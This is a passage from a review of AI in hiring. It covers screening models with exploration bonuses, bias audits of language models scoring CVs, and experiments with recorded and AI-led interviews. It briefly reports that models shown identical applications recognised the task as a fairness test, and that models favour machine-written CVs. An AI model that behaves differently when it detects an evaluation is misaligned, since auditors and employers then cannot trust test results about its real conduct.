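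The employer can take a middle way between the two scores by adding an allowance for uncertainty to its best estimate of each applicant's quality. After the signal arrives, the standard deviation of the remaining uncertainty is 0.45 for a familiar applicant and 0.83 for an unfamiliar one. If the employer adds that amount to each estimate and raises the cutoff to keep the total number passing the same, about 9% of the familiar group and 7.5% of the unfamiliar group pass. The average quality of those who pass falls slightly, from 1.40 to 1.35, but the employer finds out about more people of a kind it knew little about.

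### The exploration bonus

Li and colleagues built a screening model on this principle. They treat hiring as a bandit problem, named after slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A gambler has to divide coins among several machines with unknown payouts. Some coins go to the machine that has paid best so far (exploitation), and others go to machines that might turn out to be better (exploration). In a contextual bandit, the gambler sees some information before each choice. For an employer, that information is the application, the choice is whether to interview, and the reward is a hire, minus the cost of the interview.

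Their exploring model uses a method called the upper confidence bound. It scores each applicant as

score = p + 1.96 × √[(x − m)ᵀ V⁻¹ (x − m)]

where p is the estimated chance that an interview would lead to a hire, x is the list of the applicant's features and m is the average of those features. V adds up how much the features vary among the people in the training data, so it grows as the firm interviews more people. The second term is the exploration bonus. It is large for applicants who differ from the average in ways the data rarely contain. The factor of 1.96 makes the score the top of a 95% confidence interval, so the model ranks applicants by how good they might plausibly be.

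For a single yes-or-no trait, the square root is √[(1 − f) / (nf)], where n is the number of people in the data and f is the share who have the trait. With 2,500 people, the root is 0.20 for a trait that 25 of them have and 0.02 for a trait that half of them have. If the firm then interviews another 75 people with the rare trait, its root falls to about 0.10. The bonus shrinks as the model gets more data, and an applicant's chances then depend on the estimate.

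The bonus depends on every feature, including education and work history, so a White applicant with an unusual career can get a larger bonus than a Black applicant with a standard one. In principle, this directly remedies the exclusion of atypical candidates. But the main results concern race, ethnicity and sex, so it is unclear how much people with unusual careers would gain.

### What the models did with one firm's applicants

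The data cover 88,666 applications to a Fortune 500 company between January 2016 and April 2019, for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science that all required a bachelor's degree. Recruiters rejected 95% of applicants on the application alone, and 10% of the interviews led to a hire.

Li and colleagues trained two models on the 2,617 people whom the firm interviewed in 2016 and 2017. Both used a standard statistical method to predict whether an applicant, if interviewed, would be offered a job and accept it. The ordinary model ranked applicants by that prediction, and the exploring model added the bonus. Each then chose from the 39,947 applicants of 2018 and early 2019, picking as many people as the recruiters had interviewed and updating after every 100 applicants. The models ran on old records and did not affect who was hired.

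| | All applicants | Recruiters' choices | Ordinary model | Exploring model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black or Hispanic | 13.3% | 9.4% | 4.2% | 24.3% |
| White | 28.5% | 33.8% | 40.2% | 33.0% |
| Asian | 58.2% | 56.8% | 55.5% | 42.6% |
| Women | 34% | 34% | 41% | 38% |
| Estimated share hired after interview | | 10% | 32% | 27% |

Both models would have selected more women for interviews than the recruiters did. The ordinary model would have cut the share of Black and Hispanic interviewees by more than half, while the exploring model would have more than doubled it.

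These shares imply that the recruiters selected Black and Hispanic applicants, taken together, at 0.60 times the rate of White applicants, and the ordinary model at 0.22 times. The exploring model selected Black and Hispanic applicants at the highest rate. It selected White applicants at 0.63 times that rate and Asian applicants at 0.40 times. All three ways of screening would therefore fail the four-fifths rule for at least one group. Asian applicants lost so much under the exploring model because they made up 58% of the pool, and its formula gives little bonus for a common feature.

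The ordinary model's result for Black and Hispanic applicants is the opposite of what Cowgill reports for racial minorities at the software company, although women gained at both firms. The firms, jobs and labels all differed, and no study has isolated the reason. Cowgill's theory offers one possible explanation. Recruiters at the Fortune 500 firm varied a lot in how many people they let through, but they seem to have ranked applicants in much the same order, so their differences in leniency may have produced few interviews with the kinds of people they all ranked low.

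### Estimating how good the unhired would have been

The ethnic mix of each model's choices comes from a direct count, because the firm knew every applicant's stated race. The hiring rates in the last row are estimates, because many of the people a model chose never had an interview. Li and colleagues dealt with these missing outcomes in three ways.

One approach was to look only at people who were interviewed. Those whom either model scored higher were more likely to be hired, while the recruiters' implied preferences had either no relationship with hiring or a slightly negative one. Of the interviewees whom the ordinary model would rank in the top half but the recruiters would not, 17% were hired, compared with 7% of those whom the recruiters would rank there but the model would not.

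The 32%, 27% and 10% come from a reweighting method. If recruiters interview one in twenty people with a certain profile, and the model would choose all twenty, the outcome of that one interview counts twenty times. This works if the person interviewed was no better than the other nineteen in ways the data do not show. That is plausible here, because recruiters never met the applicants and saw little beyond the standardised fields that the models used. The estimates still depend heavily on a small number of people. The exploring model chose about 550 Black or Hispanic applicants in the later period, but recruiters had interviewed only about 210, and the model would not have picked all of those.

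The firm assigned applications to recruiters at random, which makes it possible to test whether recruiters had some unrecorded insight. If they were good judges, the strict ones should have ended up with better interviewees than the lenient ones, but they did not. Random assignment also helps identify borderline applicants, who got an interview only because a lenient recruiter read their application. Of those with high scores from the exploring model, 8.5% were hired, against 6.3% of those with low scores. For the ordinary model, the figures were 8.5% and 5.6%. Under both models, high scorers were hired more often, but the gaps are small enough to be due to chance. The clearest difference among borderline applicants was in their ethnic mix. Of those the ordinary model scored highly, 4.5% were Black or Hispanic, against 13.9% of those it scored low.

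So there is good evidence that recruiters at this firm were poor at predicting which candidates would be hired. It is less certain that either model would have nearly tripled the hiring rate, because the borderline comparison produces much smaller gains.

Li and colleagues also measure quality by whether the firm hired the candidate, so a model that predicts hiring well will carry over any bias among interviewers. Performance ratings would be a better test, but they had ratings for only 180 of the people hired. Among these, the people recruiters would have been most likely to pick were less likely to get a top rating. The models' scores were weakly related to ratings or unrelated, depending on the version of the model.

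### Variations on the exploring model

A model that uses applicants' race and gives a bonus for rare characteristics is open to legal challenge, so Li and colleagues also tested a version without race, ethnicity and sex. The share of Black and Hispanic interviewees fell from 24% to 14%, still above the recruiters' 9.4%, and the estimated hiring rate fell only slightly. The share of Asian interviewees rose from 43% to 63%, because the model no longer used their race, which was their most common feature, and their less common schooling and work histories now earned them a bonus. The share of White interviewees fell from 33% to 23%.

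Li and colleagues also tried the ordinary model with a quota that matched the mix of applicants. Its estimated hiring rate was about 10%, no better than the recruiters'. The quota applied to each batch of 100 applicants, so the model picked about one Black or Hispanic interviewee per batch, whether the batch contained several strong candidates or none. They consider this a general problem for firms that hire continuously. A quota over a longer period would be less restrictive, though, so the result is mainly evidence against quotas over short periods.

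The exploring model doesn't guarantee diversity either. In simulations where the quality of a minority group declined, it sharply cut the number it chose from that group. In another simulation, the researchers made Black applicants steadily better during 2018, until every one of them would have been hired. The exploring model detected the improvement much sooner than the ordinary one, which was choosing too few Black applicants to detect it.

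In the real data, neither model visibly learned anything over the 16 months. The exploring model's choices stayed as diverse at the end as at the start, which could mean that the Black and Hispanic applicants it chose were good enough for it to keep choosing applicants like them. But the set-up also slowed its learning, because it could add an outcome to its data only when recruiters had interviewed an applicant it chose. Its uncertainty, and with it the bonus, stayed higher than it would have in live use. The 24% is therefore better evidence of exploration's early effect than of its long-run effect.

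### Why a firm may not want to explore

With exploration, the firm would have made more hires per interview than it did with its recruiters, and its interviewees would have been more diverse. But it would have made fewer hires per interview than with the ordinary model. The reweighted estimates are 27 hires per 100 interviews with exploration and 32 without it. This difference matters because the firm's own staff conduct the interviews, and they have other work to do.

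For those five hires, the firm gets knowledge that is useful only if it keeps hiring for similar jobs. A company that takes on two claims clerks a year is unlikely to recover what it spends finding out how people with career gaps turn out. Li and colleagues note that the ordinary model may do as well or better where a firm already has plenty of data and the applicants are not changing. The manager with a vacancy to fill bears the burden of a failed interview, while the benefit goes to whoever hires next. That may even be a competitor, since an unusual candidate who does well has a better CV and can leave. The dispute over shared screening covers whether employers who share one tool explore less than they would separately.

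The gain may also shrink if more firms explore. A single firm that explores can hire good people whom others overlook. If every firm did it, they would compete for the same people, which would help those candidates but give each firm less reason to pay for the search.

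## Language models as CV readers

An employer that hires two claims clerks a year has too few records to train its own screening model. It can still use a language model, a program trained on enormous amounts of text to answer almost any written request. The employer supplies the advert and the CV and asks for a score. Because this requires no data on past hires, the firm's old habits don't shape the score. The score reflects associations the model learned from its training text and from later training in which developers corrected its answers. Researchers can't easily identify these associations by inspecting the model, so they test its responses instead.

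### Two ways of reading a CV

The method that takes less computation uses an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. An embedding model converts the advert and each CV into a list, and the software ranks the CVs by their cosine similarity to the advert, a measure of how closely two lists point in the same direction. If the squares of the numbers in each list add up to 1, the similarity is the sum of the products of matching numbers. With two numbers per list, an advert at (0.8, 0.6) has a similarity of 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96 to a CV at (0.6, 0.8) and 0.80 to a CV at (1, 0). Real lists are far longer, and their individual numbers have no obvious meaning.

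Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, tested whether the method could sort CVs by occupation, using 554 CVs and 571 job descriptions from nine occupations. CVs from the advertised occupation were closer to the job description than other CVs were, but only by 0.044 on average. With a gap that small, a minor change in the text may move a CV up or down the list.

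The other way is to give the model a prompt, an instruction in ordinary language to score a CV, rank several, or answer yes or no. *AutoScreen-FW* (2026) describes systems of both kinds. In one, the software looks up recruiters' criteria and has the model score five parts of the CV against them, including skills, work experience and education.

### Paired tests on a model

A paired test works on a model much as it does on employers, except that it takes up no recruiter's time and the application reaches the model without passing through an applicant-tracking system. Gao and colleagues took 6,006 real US adverts for entry-level jobs and made four pairs of profiles for each, 24,024 in total. They prompted the model to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to offering a phone screen.

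The answer from GPT-3.5-turbo, a 2023 model from OpenAI, was yes for only the White name in 953 pairs and for only the Black name in 443. The difference of 510 pairs, out of 24,024, is a gap of 2.12 percentage points. In the other 94% of pairs, both names got the same answer, so those pairs don't affect the gap.

### Findings from 2024 to 2026

Wilson and Caliskan put first names typical of Black or White men and women at the top of CVs, selected the 10% of CVs closest to each job description, and compared how often each group was selected. They ran 27 tests, covering three embedding models and nine occupations. CVs with White names were selected significantly more often in 85.1% of the tests, and those with Black names in 8.6%. Male names were favored in 51.9% and female names in 11.1%. White men's names were selected more often than Black men's in every comparison.

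The 85.1% is the share of tests with a significant gap, not the size of the gap, and it depends on which names were used. In the main experiment, the White names were about 5.5 times as common as the Black names in a large collection of text, to mirror the US population. When Wilson and Caliskan used equally common names, the models favored Black names in 51.9% of tests and White names in 22.2%. The models may therefore have responded to a name's familiarity as much as to race. This would still disadvantage Black applicants, whose names are rarer in practice. All three models derive from Mistral-7B, a 2023 model, so the result is now mainly of historical interest.

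Tests of prompted models soon found the opposite. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues used 801 real applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*. Each application had a CV and the transcript of a recorded interview. They made eight versions of each, one for every combination of four racial groups and two sexes, and asked eight models for a hiring recommendation from 1 to 5. The models generally rated women moderately higher than men, and Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants moderately higher than White ones. With GPT-3.5, the pattern held when they reworded the prompt, left out the interview or moved the job to a mostly White district. Knowledge at Wharton reports that a later version of the study, with 11 models, found modest gaps in the same direction, often of a few percentage points.

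VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025) summarises a larger experiment by An, Huang, Lin and Tai, who had five models score about 361,000 invented CVs from 0 to 100. All five gave women higher scores than men, and most gave Black men lower scores than White men. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored Black women 0.38 points above White men, White women 0.22 above and Black men 0.30 below. Such gaps affect only applicants near the cutoff. If everyone who scored at least 80 went forward, about 35% of applicants, the gaps would raise Black women's chances by 1.7 percentage points and lower Black men's by 1.4. An average for Black applicants of both sexes would hide most of this effect, because Black women's gains and Black men's losses largely cancel out.

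Gao and colleagues then ran the same test on 14 models released between 2023 and 2026. The table shows the results for eight of them. A plus sign means that the White or male names did better, and an asterisk marks a gap small enough to be due to chance.

| Model | Released | Share of yes answers (race test) | White minus Black, points | Men minus women, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 91% | +2.12 | +1.92 |
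| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 25% | −0.35* | −5.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 48% | −0.61 | −1.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | 42% | −3.01 | −0.84 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | November 2024 | 52% | −0.16* | −0.53 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | August 2025 | 44% | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | 78% | −0.14* | +0.11* |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 65% | −1.60 | −0.67 |

Of the 13 models from 2024 onwards, nine favoured Black names and four showed no clear gap. Ten of the 12 also tested for sex bias favoured women. No model after GPT-3.5-turbo significantly favoured White or male names.

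Most of these gaps are small relative to the share of yes answers. GPT-3.5-turbo's gap is as wide in percentage points as the one Kline and colleagues found among employers, but the model's yes rate was about 90%, while employers contacted only about a quarter of applicants. Applicants with Black names therefore got about 8% fewer contacts from employers and about 2% fewer yes answers from the model. Llama-3.1-8B had the largest racial gap, with an impact ratio of about 0.93 for White names. The exception is Claude 3 Haiku, whose yes rate was roughly 22% for men and 28% for women, a ratio of about 0.79, so changing the first name was enough to fail the four-fifths rule.

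A candidate's name may affect individual decisions even when the average racial gap is near zero. Claude 3 Haiku showed no clear racial gap, yet it gave different answers to the two names in 2,282 pairs. Of the roughly 6,000 profiles it accepted under a White name, it rejected about 1,100, or 18%, under a Black one. Slightly more were accepted under the Black name and rejected under the White one, so the two acceptance rates were nearly equal. Some of these differences may be instability that any small edit, or even repeating the same request, would produce, but equal candidates can still get different answers for irrelevant reasons.

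Audits from the second half of 2026 find that names have smaller effects in newer models. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested five current models, including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and Qwen3.5-397B, on hiring, lending and medical triage. They chose their main test before collecting data and asked the models for ratings, yes-or-no decisions and rankings of four applicants. After correcting for the number of tests, they found no statistically significant gap in any of their 36 planned comparisons between White applicants and another group. The gap in shortlisting decisions was 0.2 points, and the margin of error ruled out a gap above about half a point.

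That is an average over five models, so one of them could still have a gap. Gao and colleagues had also tested Qwen3.5-397B and found a gap of 1.04 points in favour of Black names, which would shift the average of five models by only about 0.2. Vohra and Ravikiran also used only 12 basic applications for each field. Their result is good evidence that recent models do not share a large bias by name, but weaker evidence about any single model.

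### Why the results conflict

The change between generations is less clear than Gao and colleagues' table suggests, because it depends on one model from 2023, and other audits of GPT-3.5 got different results. In another audit, *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made 12 versions of each of 2,484 CVs and had five models, most of them older, estimate a salary. Every model gave the male versions the higher average estimate, by 1% to 2.8%.

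| Audit | What GPT-3.5 had to do | Result by race | Result by sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaebler and colleagues | Rate real teaching applications from 1 to 5 | Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants higher | Women higher |
| VoxDev | Score invented CVs from 0 to 100 | Black women highest, Black men lowest | Women higher |
| Gao and colleagues | Answer yes or no to a short profile | White names ahead | Men ahead |
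| Keita and colleagues | Estimate a salary from a full CV | No consistent pattern across models | Men higher |

OpenAI released several versions of GPT-3.5, which may explain some of these conflicting results but cannot explain all of them. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* cites two audits of CV screening by the same version, one of which found extensive racial and gender bias and the other none.

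Language models can favour women on one task and men on another, so an audit of only one task can miss one of the biases. Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026), in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, asked seven models from 2023 and 2024 whether they would hire a candidate and, separately, what salary they would offer. Across all the models, women were about 14% more likely to be hired than men with identical CVs, but most of the models offered women slightly less money.

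The choice between rating and ranking seems to matter less. Earlier work on charitable aid found that models favoured minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalised some when ranking them side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran looked for the same reversal in hiring and did not find it. The order of the list did affect their rankings. The first candidate gained 0.11 places on average, an effect at least comparable to that of any name. If software passes CVs to a model in order of arrival, early applicants could gain a slight advantage, as they do with recruiters who read from the top.

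How similar the candidates are also affects the result. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed the models four identical applications under different names, the models always declared a tie. They did the same when the applications differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood. Asked afterwards what the request was for, they nearly always said it was a test of fairness. An obvious audit may therefore reveal little about how a model behaves in actual use, where the candidates differ. Vohra and Ravikiran avoided this problem by having the models rank applicants of mixed quality, with each racial group appearing equally often at each level.

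*Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, 2026) found that many models couldn't consistently pick the better-qualified of two CVs. When the candidates were equally qualified, the models did not reliably decline to choose, and they selected some groups more often than others. Irrelevant details can influence a model's choice more when it is poor at judging qualifications.

These tests may differ most from real screening in the information they give the model and the way they make it answer. Gao and colleagues gave each model the firm, job title, location and date of the advert but not its text, supplied the candidate's profile as structured data, and required a one-word answer. They also switched off the step-by-step reasoning that newer models can do before answering. Their test therefore shows the direction of a model's bias when it answers immediately. An employer would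 normally include the full advert and CV, and perhaps some company information. Keita and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Karvonen and Marks in which realistic context of this kind produced gaps of up to 12 percentage points in interview rates, in favour of Black and female candidates. Twelve points is four times the largest racial gap in Gao and colleagues' test.

Turning on a model's reasoning seems to narrow the gaps between groups. In a small extra test, Vohra and Ravikiran turned reasoning on for two models, and the slight advantage of Black names in ratings shrank. But Gerszberg and colleagues found that asking models to explain their answers did not reliably reduce the gap between men and women, and made the models 15 to 40% less likely to hire anyone. Telling the models to be fair did not reliably reduce the gap either.

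Several of these researchers suspect that developers overcorrected when they trained the models to avoid discrimination. That would explain the change after 2023, but these audits compare finished models and do not isolate the effect of that training. Testing the same models before and after it would help. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) includes both versions of ten open models, but it studies whether models share biases. Until the cause is clear, an employer can't assume that a result for one model applies to another, or even to the same model with a different prompt.

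### What a name test misses

A test that varies only the name misses proxies for race and sex in the rest of the CV. When Gaebler and colleagues removed names and pronouns from the teaching applications, the impact ratios hardly changed, and the models could still accurately infer the applicants' race and sex from what remained. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites a similar finding for nine open models, which could detect identity from the prose of anonymised CVs.

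The wording of a CV can matter more than the name. Keita and colleagues' male and female versions differed in name, title, pronouns and descriptions, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. To separate the effect of the descriptions, they swapped them on 300 CVs and tested four models, each in the role of an ordinary recruiter and of a senior expert. The male descriptions raised the estimated salary in all eight combinations, while the male name, title and pronouns raised it in four. Men and women who describe the same work differently could therefore get different scores even if the model isn't given their names. Wilson and Caliskan cite evidence of such differences, with women more often using words such as "cared" and "volunteered", and men "repaired" and "competed".

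For disability, the main evidence is a 2024 study by Glazko and colleagues, which added disability-related items, such as an award, to otherwise identical CVs and asked GPT-4 to rank them. An extra award should, if anything, raise a CV's ranking, but it lowered it. According to Wilson and Caliskan, the CVs that mentioned disability came first in only 25% of cases. Instructions about fairness and inclusion reduced the bias. The study and the model are now old, so the finding needs repeating on newer models. Human employers set a low standard for comparison. A review of field experiments from 2005 to 2020, cited by Keita and colleagues, found that they discriminated against disabled applicants at least as severely as against ethnic minorities.

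Dialect can also signal race. In a 2024 study by Hofmann and colleagues, models suggested less prestigious jobs for people who wrote in African American English. Vohra and Ravikiran note that the models responded more favorably when the text stated a person's race than when only the dialect implied it. Their own finding of no gap by name may therefore not extend to dialect. Most of these audits also use American groups and names. For caste in India, *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) reports one study in which models shortlisted dominant-caste names more often and another that found no significant effect of caste, gender or region.

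The wording of a job advert can also affect how models rate candidates. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026) gave six small open models invented adverts and asked them to rate, from 1 to 10, how strongly they would recommend each job to candidates whose profiles were identical except for a label stating sex or race. Ratings for women averaged 7.53 for adverts with words such as "collaborative" and 6.72 for adverts with words such as "competitive". Ratings for men averaged 7.11 and 6.85, a difference that could be due to chance.

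For race, Kitahara and Yamaguchi compared adverts that welcomed underrepresented candidates with adverts that asked for "seamless cultural fit" and a polished style. With the second kind, the average score fell from 8.45 to 6.25 for Black candidates and from 7.16 to 6.16 for White candidates. They describe this as a penalty for non-White candidates, but White candidates had the lowest average with both kinds of advert. The more exclusive wording removed an advantage that the welcoming wording had given to everyone else. The result is still striking because a recruiter who rewrites an advert may not realise that this also changes the scoring. However, the study differs from most screening because the task was to recommend jobs to candidates, whose race and sex were explicitly labelled.

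### CVs written by a model

Many applicants now use language models to write their CVs, and a model may also read them. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, tested whether models favour their own writing, using 2,245 CVs that people had written before these tools became common. Models wrote a new version of each opening summary from the rest of the CV, and each model then chose between its own summary and the human one. Xu and colleagues measured the bias as the share of choices that went to the model's own summary minus the share that went to the human one, after adjusting for measurable features of the writing. The bias ranged from 67 to 82 points for the five larger models. GPT-4o's was 82 points, which means that it picked its own summary about 91% of the time. The models also tended to choose their own summary when human readers had judged the human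 one to be better.

The preference seems to be for machine writing in general more than for a model's own writing. When the choice was between two models' summaries, the bias was much weaker, and GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek-V3's summaries to its own. Applicants may therefore lose little by using a different tool from the employer's, but could lose more by using none.

To estimate the effect on a shortlist, Xu and colleagues simulated hiring in 24 occupations. In each run, five candidates each had two summaries, one written by a person and one by the evaluating model, and the ten summaries competed for four places. Depending on the occupation, candidates with a summary by the model were 23 to 60% more likely to be shortlisted. This is probably close to a worst case. In the paired test, the models saw only the summaries, without the work history or a job advert, and in the simulation, only style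 could separate the two versions of each candidate. Among real applicants, differences in experience should count for more.

The bias is also fairly easy to reduce. Telling the models to ignore whether a person or a machine had written the text cut it from 82 to 61 points for GPT-4o and from 79 to 30 for LLaMA-3.3-70B. Adding two small models that had little of this bias and taking a majority vote reduced it to 23–30 points for all three models tested.

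This preference could reduce or increase diversity. It penalises people who write their own CVs, and Xu and colleagues warn that the style of the dominant models could become entrenched, although they did not simulate repeated rounds of hiring. But a writing tool can also help someone with good experience and poor written English get past a reader who would have marked them down for it. Which effect is larger depends on who uses the tools, and the experiment had no data on that.

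### Unusual careers

None of these audits compared matched CVs with and without an eight-month break or a change of occupation, and published tests of this kind are hard to find. The closest result from a CV audit is that one of the two conflicting audits of GPT-3.5 found discrimination by pregnancy status, though it found no racial or gender bias.

*BiasLab* (2026) instead asked ten models for their opinion of candidates with employment gaps. All ten leaned towards the view that these candidates do the job as well as others, DeepSeek V3.2 most weakly and GPT-5.2 most strongly. This is mildly encouraging, but a model's opinion about a group is a poor guide to how it will score a particular CV. The evidence on dialect is a reason for caution, because models that responded well to an explicit label treated people worse when the same information was only implied, as an employment gap is by the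 dates on a CV.

The design of the system can make a difference too. *Modeling Fairness in Recruitment AI via Information Flow* (2025) analyses a recruitment system that matches skills and experience but ignores dates and continuity of employment. A career break can't lower the score at the matching step, although the recruiter or the client may still object to it later. The paper traces how information moves through one system and doesn't test it with applicants. It suggests that employers that don't want gaps to count could leave dates out of what the model sees.

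Atypical candidates may also present the same ability in an unfamiliar way. In *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, Chen and Xiao (2026) wrote profiles with fixed levels of competence and varied only the CV's wording, structure and polish, and how cleanly software had extracted its text. They checked that each version contained the same evidence of competence. The decisions of six open models still changed, even among models that were good at identifying the stronger candidates. Someone whose CV follows the conventions of another industry or country could be at a disadvantage for that reason alone. Chen and Xiao did not vary the careers themselves, but their paired design would suit that test well. A researcher could submit the claims clerk's CV with the eight months filled, left blank or explained, and count how often the decision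 changes.

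## Automated interviews, and who stays in the process

Software may interview applicants who pass the CV screen, score their interviews, or do both. This can change the mix of people in two ways. The software may score groups differently from recruiters, and some applicants may withdraw when they see what the interview involves, because it requires them to do something new and the CV screen did not.

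### What the software takes in and puts out

In a recorded, or asynchronous, interview, the applicant records answers to set questions without a live interviewer. *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial platform that more than 60% of Fortune 100 companies used. It asks five questions, such as how the applicant dealt with a change of course during an assignment. Applicants can practise for a minute and then speak for up to two minutes.

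Software transcribes the answers, and a language-processing model extracts features from the text. A second model, trained on more than 125,000 expert-rated interviews, turns the features into scores from 0 to 5 for communication, adaptability and other qualities. The final score is their average. This tool uses only the transcript, even when the applicant records a video, though some other tools could also use sound or images.

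The tool has no access to the CV either, so the claims clerk's eight-month break would matter only if it came up in an answer. The clerk's way of speaking and the quality of the transcript would matter more.

In an interview led by an AI voice, speech recognition turns the applicant's words into text, a language model writes the next question, which can follow up on an earlier answer, and a speech generator reads it aloud. The result may be a score, a written report on the applicant's skills, or just a recording and transcript for a recruiter to assess.

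### Who finishes a recorded interview

Starting in April 2024, Avery and colleagues advertised three real technology jobs in the United States: programmer, web designer and content creator. They told the 3,296 applicants that they had passed the first stage, and randomly assigned each to one of three next steps.

| Next step | People invited | Share who completed it |
|---|---|---|
| Click a link to confirm interest | 667 | 85% |
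| Live interview on Zoom | 94 | 68% |
| Recorded interview | 2,535 | 40% |

More than half of the people who would otherwise have stayed dropped out when the interview was recorded. Any interview would lose some of them, so the live interview is the fairer comparison. With only 94 people, the live interview's true completion rate could be from about 59% to 77%, but even 59% is far above the recorded interview's 40%.

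Within the recorded group, the researchers also varied whether applicants recorded audio or video, and whether the invitation named AI or the hiring team as the judge. Video lowered completion by 6 percentage points. Naming AI lowered it by 3 points, which could be due to chance. Most of the loss therefore came from the recorded format, and little, if any, came from applicants expecting AI to judge them.

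The recorded format left the employer with a pool half the size but about equally qualified, as measured by CV score. Among applicants in the top tenth by that score, 92% completed the process in the group that only had to click, compared with 44% in the recorded group. Avery and colleagues stress this loss of the best-qualified applicants, but the proportional loss was about the same among all applicants.

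Men and women were about equally likely to confirm their interest with a click, but women were 5.1 percentage points less likely than men to finish a recorded interview. This made the remaining pool about 5 points more male than in the click-only group, a difference just short of the usual standard of statistical significance. There was no similar pattern by race.

To find out why people quit, the researchers showed 606 people with suitable skills one of the job adverts and an invitation to either a recorded or a live interview. Those invited to a recorded interview guessed that the employer had invited 35% of applicants, compared with 21% for the live one. They also rated the process less fair, at 6.6 out of 10 compared with 7.8. When the analysis accounted for such beliefs, the format no longer predicted whether people expected to finish. Discomfort with technology didn't explain the difference.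 An employer might therefore keep more people by inviting fewer and telling them so, though the researchers tested this only with hypothetical invitations.

*Does Artificial Intelligence Help or Hurt Gender Diversity?* (Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci, 2024), an earlier study in which AI had a larger role in assessment, reports two field experiments on recruitment in technology. According to *How AI recruitment reduces gender bias in traditionally male-dominated workplaces*, an article by Sapia.ai, which makes the tool, the first experiment invited over 700 people to a written chat interview for a web designer job and randomly told them that either AI or a person would assess them. The gap between men's and women's completion rates was smaller among those told AI would assess them, and a survey suggested that women expected less bias from AI.

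The 2026 experiment is inconclusive on this point. Men's lead in completing recorded interviews was 2 points smaller when AI judged them, but the margin of error was about 8 points either way. The two findings are compatible if women prefer an AI judge to a human one but dislike recording themselves. Applicants' reactions may also change with experience. In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026), an online experiment with 1,919 people, 75% said AI had already evaluated them.

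### How scores change the shortlist

Avery and colleagues compared the platform's scores with those of four professional recruiters who assessed the same answers, for the 1,019 people in the main analysis who finished a recorded interview. A separate commercial tool scored applicants' CVs, including those of people who never did an interview.

| | Men | Underrepresented minorities (mostly Black and Hispanic) |
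|---|---|---|
| Everyone who finished a recorded interview | 58.8% | 32.4% |
| Recruiters' top quarter | 62.9% | 30.3% |
| AI tool's top quarter | 48.1% | 37.4% |
| AI tool's top tenth | 42.2% | 42.0% |
| CV tool's top quarter | 55.7% | 28.9% |

The AI tool's shortlists had more women and more minority applicants than the recruiters'. The recruiters gave so many people the same high score that their top tenth and top quarter were the same group.

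Neither shortlist meets the four-fifths rule. About 44% of all applicants were women. Counting both drop-outs and scoring, women reached the recruiters' top quarter at about 0.75 times the rate of men, and men reached the AI tool's top quarter at about 0.73 times the rate of women. These ratios combine three jobs with very different shares of women, so the figures for each job could differ. Women scored 0.19 points higher than men on the tool's five-point scale, but the gap halved when the researchers adjusted for job choice and other background differences, so these differences may explain part of it.

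Whether the AI tool corrected a bias or introduced one depends on which scores better reflect ability. A year later, Avery and colleagues found LinkedIn profiles for about 80% of the applicants. Applicants whose AI score was one standard deviation higher were 7 percentage points more likely to have a new job or role, compared with 4 points for the recruiters' score. When the analysis included both scores, the recruiters' score added almost no predictive power. The AI score was equally predictive for men and women.

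This is modest evidence in favour of the AI tool. The score explained only about 2% of the variation in who got a new job, and its lead over the recruiters on that outcome was not statistically significant at the usual level. Getting a new job also depends on other employers' choices, and if some of them use the same popular platform, the score could partly predict decisions made with the same tool.

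The recruiters' scoring had weaknesses. Their scores for later answers closely followed their score for the first (correlations above 0.8, against about 0.5 for the AI tool), and their scores were less predictive later in the day. There were only four recruiters, though, so these patterns may be personal habits.

The earlier experiments also suggest that using AI leaves more women in the process. Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci report that it more than doubled women's share of the top applicants in some cases. When evaluators could see the AI's scores, they stopped rating women lower than men. The researchers also calculated that the tool would have to be substantially biased against women before it left fewer of them than a process without AI.

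### Interviews led by an AI voice

*Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) reports the largest experiment on AI interviewers. The researchers worked with PSG Global Solutions, which recruits customer service staff in the Philippines for American and European companies. Between March and June 2025, they randomly assigned 67,056 applications to an AI interviewer, a human interviewer or a choice between the two. The AI followed the recruiters' interview guide and said at the start that it was not human. A human recruiter always reviewed the interview and the results of a standardised test, then decided whether to make an offer.

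Of every 1,000 applicants assigned to an AI interviewer, 97 received an offer and 54 were still in the job a month after starting. With human interviewers, the figures were 87 and 46. Jabarian and Henkel reported in a 2026 revision that the people hired after AI interviews were no less productive.

One likely reason is that the AI let more people finish. In the transcripts, human interviewers ended about 25% of interviews early because the applicant failed some requirement, such as living close enough, while the AI ended about 7% that way. The AI also covered an average of 6.8 topics, compared with 5.5 for human interviewers. Recruiters gave the AI's interviews fewer of the lowest ratings and about as many of the highest, so the gain came from people who would otherwise have received low ratings.

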